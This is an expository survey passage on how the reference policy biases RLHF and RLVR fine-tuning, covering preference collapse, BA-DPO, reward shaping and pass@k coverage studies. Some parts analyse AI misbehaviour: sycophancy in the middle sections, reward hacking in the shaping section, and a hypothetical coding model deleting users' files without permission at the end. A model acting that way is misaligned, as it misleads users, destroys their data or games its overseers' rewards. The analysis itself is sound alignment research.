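Each p is the probability of one answer when only these two are possible, and p_reward is proportional to exp(r/β). In the coffee example, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so coffee gets 0.56/0.62, or 90.3%. This calculation is the log-odds identity written in probabilities. At β = 1, p_reward equals the share of people who prefer the answer, and the tuned model reproduces that share only if the reference gives both answers the same probability.

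Earlier researchers mostly attributed bias in tuned models to the reward model, either because it overfits a small set of labels or because a single reward can't represent people who disagree. Xiao and colleagues argue that the bias can arise without either fault. They add that stopping training early can reduce the bias but can't remove it. In the coffee example, training moves the policy from 80% at the reference to 90% at the optimum, so stopping partway leaves it closer to 70% than the optimum is, but still at 80% or above.

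Whether 90% is a mistake depends on what the reference's 80% represents. If it were independent evidence about a factual question, Bayes' rule would require multiplying the two. But the reference learned from text by people, whose tastes probably resemble the raters', so multiplying may count the same opinion twice. Xiao and colleagues want the model to match human shares only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

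### When the reference decides

The table shows how often the exact optimum gives an answer that 70% of people prefer.

| Reference's probability for the preferred answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 37% | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 98% |

At β = 1, a reference policy that favors the minority's answer four to one outweighs the 70% majority. At β = 0.1, that bias makes almost no difference, but the answer that 30% of people prefer almost disappears. To overturn a four-to-one bias, the majority has to exceed 80% at β = 1 but only 53.5% at β = 0.1, where a two-thirds majority overturns even a thousand-to-one bias.

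With the weak KL penalties common in practice, the reference policy's bias matters mainly where people are almost evenly split between answers or where the reward doesn't distinguish them. When two answers get exactly the same reward, the tuned model keeps the reference policy's odds between them at any β. Much of what people would call bias falls into these cases, such as which names appear in a story or which country's customs serve as the default example, because raters comparing two useful answers may not consider it.

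Fine-tuning can change traits that don't affect the reward if, in the reference policy, they occur together with traits that do. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are detailed and half are brief. 80% of the detailed ones agree with the user but only 20% of the brief ones do, so half agree overall. If the reward is one point for detail, regardless of agreement, the optimal policy at β = 1 agrees with the user 64% of the time. Lowering β makes this bias worse, and the figure approaches 80% as β approaches zero.

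When the reward r is weak relative to β, tuning changes the average of any trait g by about Cov(g, r)/β, where the covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward vary together across the reference's responses. Here the covariance is 0.15, so the formula predicts 65% at β = 1. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a similar result by Shapira and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. In that result, whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic depends on the covariance, under the base policy, between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward. The reference therefore affects the outcome through both how often it shows a trait and which other traits come with it.

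### Preference collapse and response length

If the reference policy gives one of two answers a probability of zero, the tuned model does too, even if people prefer that answer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse."

Xiao and colleagues measured how common near-collapse is by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B. They calculated the probability that the reference would give the first response if it had to give one of the two. For most prompts this probability was close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly.

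The cause is uncertain, but it may be differences in response length. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, 20 extra tokens make a response about a million times less likely.

This measurement is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it looks. A model can recommend either coffee or tea in thousands of wordings, so one sampled text may be a million times as probable as another even if the model recommends each drink half the time.

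### A penalty designed to match preferences

Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence, one of a broad family of measures of how much two distributions differ, doesn't remove the bias. The optimum still multiplies the reference probability by a function of the reward. For example, forward KL, also an f-divergence, gives 89% instead of 90% in the coffee example at β = 1. Even with a balanced reference, it gives 68%, slightly below people's preference of 70%.

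Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty whose optimum is proportional to exp(r), with no reference in it. They write the objective as the average of r + R(π), where R is an unknown function of the response's probability. At the maximum, the following sum has to be the same for every response:

r + R(π) + π · R′(π)

If π is proportional to exp(r), then r equals ln π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

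R(π) + π · R′(π) = −ln π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The last two terms don't affect the optimum because their averages are the same for every policy. C₁ averages to itself, and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of possible responses. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, so the preference-matching penalty is an entropy bonus with a weight of one.

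This objective is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference, which gives gibberish as much probability as natural text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is to the model, and it is usually low for natural text. OPT-1.3B trained with this objective had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under an ordinary KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 with this objective and 5.48 with the ordinary penalty.

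To keep the text natural, Xiao and colleagues reintroduced the reference policy as a filter. Their conditional version applies the entropy term to responses whose reference probability is at least α and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. In theory, the responses that pass the filter then match the preferences implied by the reward. But hardly any hundred-token response has a probability as high as 0.3, so the code presumably applies the threshold to single tokens, which the proof doesn't directly cover.

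They used KL divergence to measure how closely the tuned model's preference between two sampled responses matched the reward model's. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1.

| | KL penalty | Conditional preference matching, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |
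| KL divergence from the reference | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The mismatch fell by 29% but was still large. A policy that always chose a response with a 21% probability under the reward model would have the same divergence, about 1.57. The responses more than doubled in length, and many probably ran into a length limit, since several settings averaged almost exactly 256 tokens. Entropy also fell, although the penalty is supposed to increase it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the filter concentrated the model on outputs above the threshold.

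The KL-trained policy had barely moved from the reference, so most of its mismatch of 2.23 must have been there before training. These are old, small models, and the experiment is better evidence of how hard the reference's preferences are to remove than of a practical way to remove them.

### Correcting the raters but keeping the reference

Raters have biases too. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) created a case where they knew the size of the raters' bias. They ended each response in a preference dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a black or white woman or man. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on pairs of responses, with an average bias of about one point of reward toward woman-coded names and about one point toward black-coded names. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model signed with each kind of name.

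| | Woman-coded | Black-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| BA-DPO | 49.2% | 55.5% |

DPO turned a nearly balanced model into one that almost always used the favored names. The exact optimum would be even more extreme. At β = 0.1, a one-point bias should shift the log odds by roughly 10 nats, but DPO shifted them by 3.5 for woman-coded names.

BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO) adds a number to the DPO loss for each attribute the developer declares, such as a woman-coded name. This number represents how much annotators favor the attribute and is learned together with the policy. When annotators prefer a response partly because it has the attribute, the number accounts for some of that preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. The method removed about 95% of DPO's shift toward woman-coded names and 93% of its shift toward black-coded ones, without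 lowering the quality score from a separate reward model.

The votes alone can't determine how much of a shared preference is bias. If every annotator favors an attribute, they may all be biased, or the attribute may make responses better. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of each vote unchanged, but it multiplies the tuned policy's odds of producing a response with the attribute by exp(c/β).

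In practice, the policy starts at the reference and the bias number starts at zero. The bias number is easier to optimize and has its own learning rate, so it absorbs the shared preference before the policy does, and the policy stays near the reference's rate. Any value of c satisfies the objective equally well, so the starting point determines which value training reaches.

BA-DPO finished at 49.2% woman-coded names because it keeps the model near the reference's rate of 46.5%, which Ferrara and colleagues call "an accident of pretraining". The small rise was not a correction toward parity but about 5% of the shift that DPO produced in the direction the annotators favored. If the reference used woman-coded names 80% of the time, the tuned model should also stay near 80%, though the experiment didn't test a reference that skewed.

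A developer can instead choose a target rate. To move an attribute from rate p to rate t, the constant has to be

c = β · [ln(t/(1 − t)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

For the 8-billion-parameter reference this is only 0.014, and for a reference at 80% it would be −0.139. Ferrara and colleagues tried this kind of correction on a smaller model that DPO had pushed to 96% woman-coded and 99% black-coded names. They made pairs by changing only the name in the model's own answers, then trained on them with a fixed offset and no human labels. The theoretical offset lowered the rates only to about 74% and 75%. After they increased it to compensate for incomplete training, the rates averaged 50% and 47% over three runs.

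Those figures are calculated from the model's probabilities for the whole pool of names. In one run that was balanced by this measure, 69% of the signatures the model sampled still had names coded as both black and female. Ferrara and colleagues attribute this to decoding that concentrates on a few names.

Many attributes, such as answer length, have no obvious fair level, so the reference policy becomes the standard by default. With 227 real annotators who tended to prefer longer answers, DPO lengthened the 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 310 to 378 tokens, while BA-DPO lengthened them only to 344. Nobody can say that the reference's 310 tokens was the right length.

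BA-DPO also corrects only the attributes that the developer declares. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines how correcting one bias can strengthen another. Ferrara and colleagues saw this when they tested an older length penalty at its published strength on their small model. The model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and its Markdown rate, a measure of formatting adjusted for length, rose to 70%, compared with 58% for the reference and 62% for DPO.

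### Distorting the reward to counter the reference

A developer who knows that the reference leans the wrong way can exaggerate the reward in the opposite direction. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a political question. The reference gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

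| | Rewards for the two answers | Probability of the neutral answer | User's average value | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 and 2 | 23% | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 | 1.00 |

The shaped reward triples the difference between the answers. With only two answers, this is equivalent to cutting β to a third. The user gains, but the policy moves about 14 times as far from the reference in KL. Training on the true reward gives a higher total on the original objective, 1.16 against 0.69, because the resulting policy is the exact optimum. Shaping is therefore an improvement only if the developer cares more about the user's value than about staying close to the reference.

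Canceling the reference completely in this example would require adding β · ln 9, or 2.2 points, to the true gap of 1. The neutral answer would then get 73%, the share that a one-point lead implies in a preference model. In general, subtracting β · ln π_ref from the reward removes the reference from the optimum and leaves the same uniform prior that made OPT-1.3B write gibberish.

Wang and colleagues instead limit the shaped reward to between 0 and a bound B. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the developer first commits to a reward and the model then adopts the resulting optimal policy. They prove that the best bounded reward gives B to responses whose true value is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average true value that the resulting policy achieves. In the example, the threshold is 1.69, between the values of the two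 answers.

The bound B is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in a learned reward, because shaping can magnify those errors along with the real preferences. A very large reward for the neutral answer would make the policy nearly certain to give it, but amplifying a real reward model's scores in the same way could make the policy nearly certain to give a response that scores well only by mistake. Wang and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the reference grows at most in proportion to B/β, so B limits how far such an error can move the policy.

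When the reward depends only on whether a response passes a threshold, all the responses that pass get the same reward, so they keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, partly because it gives many different responses the same reward.

They tested the method only at inference time, using the shaped reward to guide a fixed model's choice of tokens. The method achieved the highest average reward in every setting, for example 3.37 against 3.10 for the same decoding method with the original reward. GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good as those from the unshaped versions in about 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would score above 50%. These tests measured general helpfulness, not political slant or any other known bias, so they don't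 show directly that the method counteracts a biased reference.

### Bias from the reward model's own pretraining

All these corrections treat the reward as a separate source of information about what people want. But developers usually build a reward model by further training a pretrained language model, and the reward model can inherit that model's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

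Reward models based on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing ever. When one developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

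The same difference appeared in the probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues measured it by using the log-odds identity in reverse. For any two models π₁ and π₂, fine-tuning π₁ with the reward β · ln(π₂/π₁) would produce π₂ at the exact optimum. They weighted these log ratios by the models' average probability for each token, so that tokens neither model would use didn't dominate. The weighted reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 Gemma-Llama pairings they compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

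They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, and with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing after roughly a third of the run. It took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference. A reward model based on Qwen, which favored communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

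Christian and colleagues mostly used one-word answers and didn't train policies against these reward models, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown. Still, the controlled runs differed only in the base model, which is strong evidence that the bias comes from pretraining. A program that checks mathematical answers has no pretraining, so RLVR with such a checker avoids this kind of bias.

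Lowering the KL coefficient β amplifies the reward model's bias but leaves the reference policy's contribution to the log odds unchanged. A reference that prefers "freedom" to "love" by four to one contributes 1.4 nats at any β. If the reward model also favors "freedom" by 0.2 points because of its own pretraining, that adds 0.2 nats at β = 1, 2 nats at β = 0.1 and 10 nats at β = 0.02. Weakening the penalty to reduce the reference's influence therefore gives more weight to the preferences the reward model inherited, which may well be the same ones if both models come from the same family.

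## Good answers the reference policy rarely gives

A fine-tuned model inherits the reference policy's preferences among rare answers as well as common ones. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct solution to a mathematics problem once in a million attempts. Whether training can make that solution common depends on what keeps it rare during training.

### Zero, unsampled or outweighed

If the reference gives an answer zero probability, so does the target distribution, whatever the reward and β. Language models almost never do this by themselves because, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, the softmax gives every token, and therefore every permitted response, a positive probability. Zeros come from sampling rules such as top-p, which at a setting of 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold at least 95% of the probability. If the model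 gives one token 96%, every other token drops to zero, and so does every answer that needs a different token at that point.

Training can also miss an answer whose probability is positive but too small. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

| Probability of a correct answer | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Chance in 8 samples | Chance in 256 samples |
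|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 8% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.8% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

RLVR runs commonly sample 8 or 16 answers per question. If all of them are wrong, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the question, because every reward equals the group's average.

Finally, training may sample a good answer, but the KL penalty outweighs its reward if β is above the crossover value. With the small penalties usual in RLVR, the objective favors practically any correct answer over a wrong one, so the difficulty is sampling a correct answer.

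Wu and colleagues prove a related result about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With a right-or-wrong reward and a fixed reference, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor of at least one, so pass@k can't fall for any k. At β = 0.1, if the reference solves a problem 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 96% of the time. If a real model can solve fewer problems after training, the cause must be something other than the exact optimum.

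### Coverage and the cost of search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this sampling cost into a general bound. They define a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the target distribution and the reference over all prompts and responses:

Cov = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

In the running mathematics example at β = 0.1, the target gives B a probability of 0.90 and the reference gives it 0.09, so the coefficient is about 10. The filter that discarded wrong answers also needed ten attempts on average. When nearly all of the target's probability is on correct answers, the coefficient is roughly one divided by the reference's total probability of giving a correct answer.

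Foster and colleagues prove that unless a learner checks a sizeable fraction of all possible responses, it must draw roughly this many samples, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the range of the reward. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from partly trained policies. Their proof uses one good response that a policy seldom produces until its parameters point in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can either search an exponentially large number of directions or keep sampling from the reference until the response appears.

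Poor coverage increases the number of samples needed, but it need not increase the number of reward checks. Ordinary online training needs more of both because it relies on good responses appearing by chance. SpannerSampling, proposed by Foster and colleagues, draws many responses from the reference but requests scores only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. This keeps the number of checks moderate however poor the coverage is, which helps when each check requires a human expert or a slow proof checker.

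The theory covers a simplified policy, the reference reweighted by the exponential of a linear function of fixed features. The hard case has only one prompt, so the learner has no easier problems to practise on. Under a further assumption, Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step replaces the coverage of whole responses with the coverage of single tokens. If a solution needs five steps and the reference gets each right 5% of the time, the whole solution takes 3.2 million attempts on average. A learner that could check each step before going on would need about 20 attempts per step, or 100 in all.

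### Hundreds of attempts by the starting model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR lets models solve problems that were previously out of reach. They reasoned that if it does, a trained model should solve more problems than its starting model even when both get hundreds of attempts. They compared each trained model with its starting model on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, giving both the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B.

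The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty.

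| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23. The trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a test on only two problems, Yue and colleagues found that the starting model could predict the trained model's solutions about as well as the starting model's own more typical ones. They inferred from these results that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

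Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts each was given. It trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions instead of its own samples, so it didn't have to find the good solutions itself.

Pass@256 dropped in these runs, but it doesn't always drop. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on MATH500, all six finished slightly above the starting model's pass@256 of 96.2%. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to GRPO left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The exact optimum can't explain this, since staying near the reference should protect coverage.

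The table also shows how far short of the optimum training stopped. Without a penalty, an optimal policy would solve every training problem on its first attempt. The starting model could solve 67.2% of those problems within 256 attempts, but after 450 steps the trained model solved only 42.5% on its first attempt.

### Questions kept, gained and lost

An average can hide changes in which problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the trained and starting models the same number of attempts at each question and sorted the questions into four groups. A question is kept if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the starting model does, and unsolved if neither does. The comparisons below use between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question and cover mathematics, science and factual questions. They also include a larger set of programming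 problems, except for the 14-billion-parameter models.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

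Losses exceed gains in every row, though 16 gains against 23 losses could easily be due to chance. The starting model for ProRL also had little left to gain in mathematics, because it already solved 1,411 of 1,547 questions.

The balance of gains and losses worsened as training went on. In a run with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, the gains had shrunk to 5 and the losses had grown to 61. On two other benchmarks, the model had a net gain at intermediate checkpoints but a net loss at the end. In a comparison that used the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and dataset, DAPO caused a net loss on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning caused none.

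Wu and colleagues then tested whether a model that is less certain of its next token also gives more varied answers. They sampled 32 responses per question and measured token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, and answer entropy, the spread of the final answers. After ProRL training, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO showed the same pattern, but in three other models both entropies fell.

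The two measures can diverge because many different texts lead to the same final answer. Training that keeps token entropy high may add variety in wording without reaching new answers. But most of these questions have one right answer, so the final answers become more concentrated whenever accuracy rises. The loss of alternative correct solutions has to be measured separately.

### What pass@k can show

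Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the pattern stayed the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the set of school problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the similar results on code, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

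Format can also make a starting model look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues found that the checkers for one set of puzzles often rejected the model's answers because of spacing or how it wrote fractions, and they corrected for this before counting.

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. After 8,192 failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 0.037%. Even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, so whether a problem is within a model's reach depends on the number of attempts allowed. Allowing many attempts also hides improvements in reliability. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time already has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), so raising its success rate to 90% hardly changes the score.

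Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide progress. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty and tested it on 976 problems from outside the training set. The starting model had failed to solve 265 of them in 256 attempts each. After two passes through the training data, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. After twenty passes, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 problems that the starting model had solved.

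Many of these changes could be luck. If a problem's success rate stays the same, a single success has a 50% chance of falling in the later test, and five successes have a 3% chance of all falling there. Only 3 of the 70 early gains had five or more correct samples. The starting model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, so the evidence for losses is stronger than the evidence for gains.

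Most of the drop in pass@256 came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training data, average pass@256 on two of the benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the recipe to give most weight to problems with few or no correct answers among eight samples and to skip those with four or more. The new recipe kept pass@256 at or above the starting model's level on all four benchmarks and raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points. This suggests that the loss of coverage comes largely from the recipe and is not inherent to RLVR.

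Chen and colleagues could train on problems with no correct samples because they penalized wrong answers directly instead of comparing them with the group's average. Making the sampled mistakes less likely shifts probability to all other answers, including correct ones the model hasn't yet produced. Many of these problems were also easier than they looked. A problem that the model has a 99% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts still yields no correct answer in eight samples 87% of the time.

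### Tasks where the trained model stays ahead

The most prominent case for prolonged training is ProRL, an NVIDIA recipe that combines a KL penalty with reference resets and trains for far longer than most. *The Invisible Leash?*, four of whose eight authors also developed ProRL, reports both successes and failures for the recipe.

| Puzzle | Start, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Start, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
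|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring a 20-vertex graph | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| One-dimensional pattern puzzles | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the first three puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. The starting model was still improving with more attempts, so these results don't prove that the solutions were absent from it. But the difference is large in practice. On boxnet, the starting model needed 16,384 attempts to match what ProRL achieved in about 512, and in graph coloring, it barely matched ProRL's first attempt after 4,096.

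Scale may matter as well. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. It reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing, and concludes that RL first discovers new reasoning patterns and later makes them reliable. Yue's and Wu's groups measured losses in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the training methods of that time, so their results don't establish limits for the much larger systems in use in late 2026.

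### New procedures from familiar steps

It is hard to tell whether a skill is new when nobody knows everything a model learned in pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model only on string puzzles. Each step applied one known rule, such as replacing "ae" with "c". RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. On harder puzzles, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs valid shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" directly.

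The pretrained model solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts. Its successful solutions mostly used single rules early in training and valid shortcuts later. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions worked less well because it also trained the model to copy any invalid steps they contained. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

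Pretraining still mattered. A model pretrained on as many reducing steps, but seldom several in a row, didn't reliably develop the shortcuts. So the starting model needed pretraining on sequences of steps, though it didn't need to contain the whole solution.

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it to remove one gate at a time. Before RL, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, using 16 attempts. It also correctly applied a simplification that training had never demonstrated or required on 7 of 9 circuits. The token limit creates the barrier in both experiments, since a model with more room could take the long route. RL taught the model a new, shorter procedure for reaching the same answers.

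Training on easier problems can make a rarely sampled solution reachable. In the five-step example, the reference had a 5% chance of getting each step right and one chance in 3.2 million of completing the solution. If easier problems raise the chance for each step to 50%, the chance of completing the solution rises to 3.1%, and eight samples include at least one complete solution 22% of the time. The starting model's probability of a complete answer therefore overstates the difficulty when training includes easier problems that share the answer's steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues for adding structure from outside, because when every sample for a problem is wrong, there is no successful solution to reinforce.

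Studies disagree on how much practice a model needs in combining skills before RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from two-part chained problems to ones with three to five parts when supervised training had included two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model knew the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with 2025 work by Lifan Yuan and coworkers, who found that RL could teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on the skills separately may not be enough to teach a model to combine them.

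*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on single problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. These averages show better generalization, but they don't show that the starting model could never solve the chains. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions in Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number. Models trained with RL generalized to longer games and to arrangements of operations they hadn't trained on, but still had difficulty with some lopsided arrangements.

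### A few decisive tokens

In late 2026, researchers still disagreed about what RL changes inside a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interpreted them as new reasoning behavior. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the output distribution but left the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Both could be right, since they measured different things.

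"Sharpening", the usual name for the view that RL adds nothing new, can mean two operations. One makes likely responses more likely without using a reward. The other, which produces the target distribution, shifts probability toward responses that earn more reward. In the running example, raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling would increase the odds of the mistake A over the correct answer B from 10:1 to 10,000:1. Reweighting by the reward at β = 0.1 favors B instead.

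In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the version without a reward on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same fourth power. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about two points but did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME, where RL had raised it from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems.

They then let the starting model write each answer but substituted the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the starting model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the starting model open with "Alright", as the RL model usually does, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. A few token choices evidently accounted for most of the improvement, although each also influenced everything written after it.

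The combination also kept more of the starting model's coverage. In 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. However, it requires running both models at every token.

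## Rare unwanted behaviours after fine-tuning

Suppose a coding model serves as the reference policy, and in one response out of a million it deletes a user's files without permission. A developer who tests it a few thousand times will almost certainly miss this behaviour, but users of a popular model will run into it. The target distribution (the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β)) gives the behaviour's frequency after ideal fine-tuning. The table assumes that all other responses earn equal reward.

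| Reward for the behaviour | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point below other responses | 1 in 22 billion | 1 in 485 trillion |
| Same as other responses | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 point above other responses | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.1, a one-point penalty makes the behaviour about 22,000 times rarer, but no finite penalty removes it completely. Over a billion responses, the reference policy would delete files about 1,000 times, while the tuned model would have a 4% chance of doing it at least once.

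The bottom row shows the case where the reward wrongly favours the behaviour. The behaviour becomes as likely as all other responses together when its reward exceeds theirs by β · ln 1,000,000, or 13.8β. That is 1.4 points at β = 0.1 but only 0.014 at β = 0.001, so under a very weak penalty a tiny reward error can overcome prior odds of a million to one against the behaviour.

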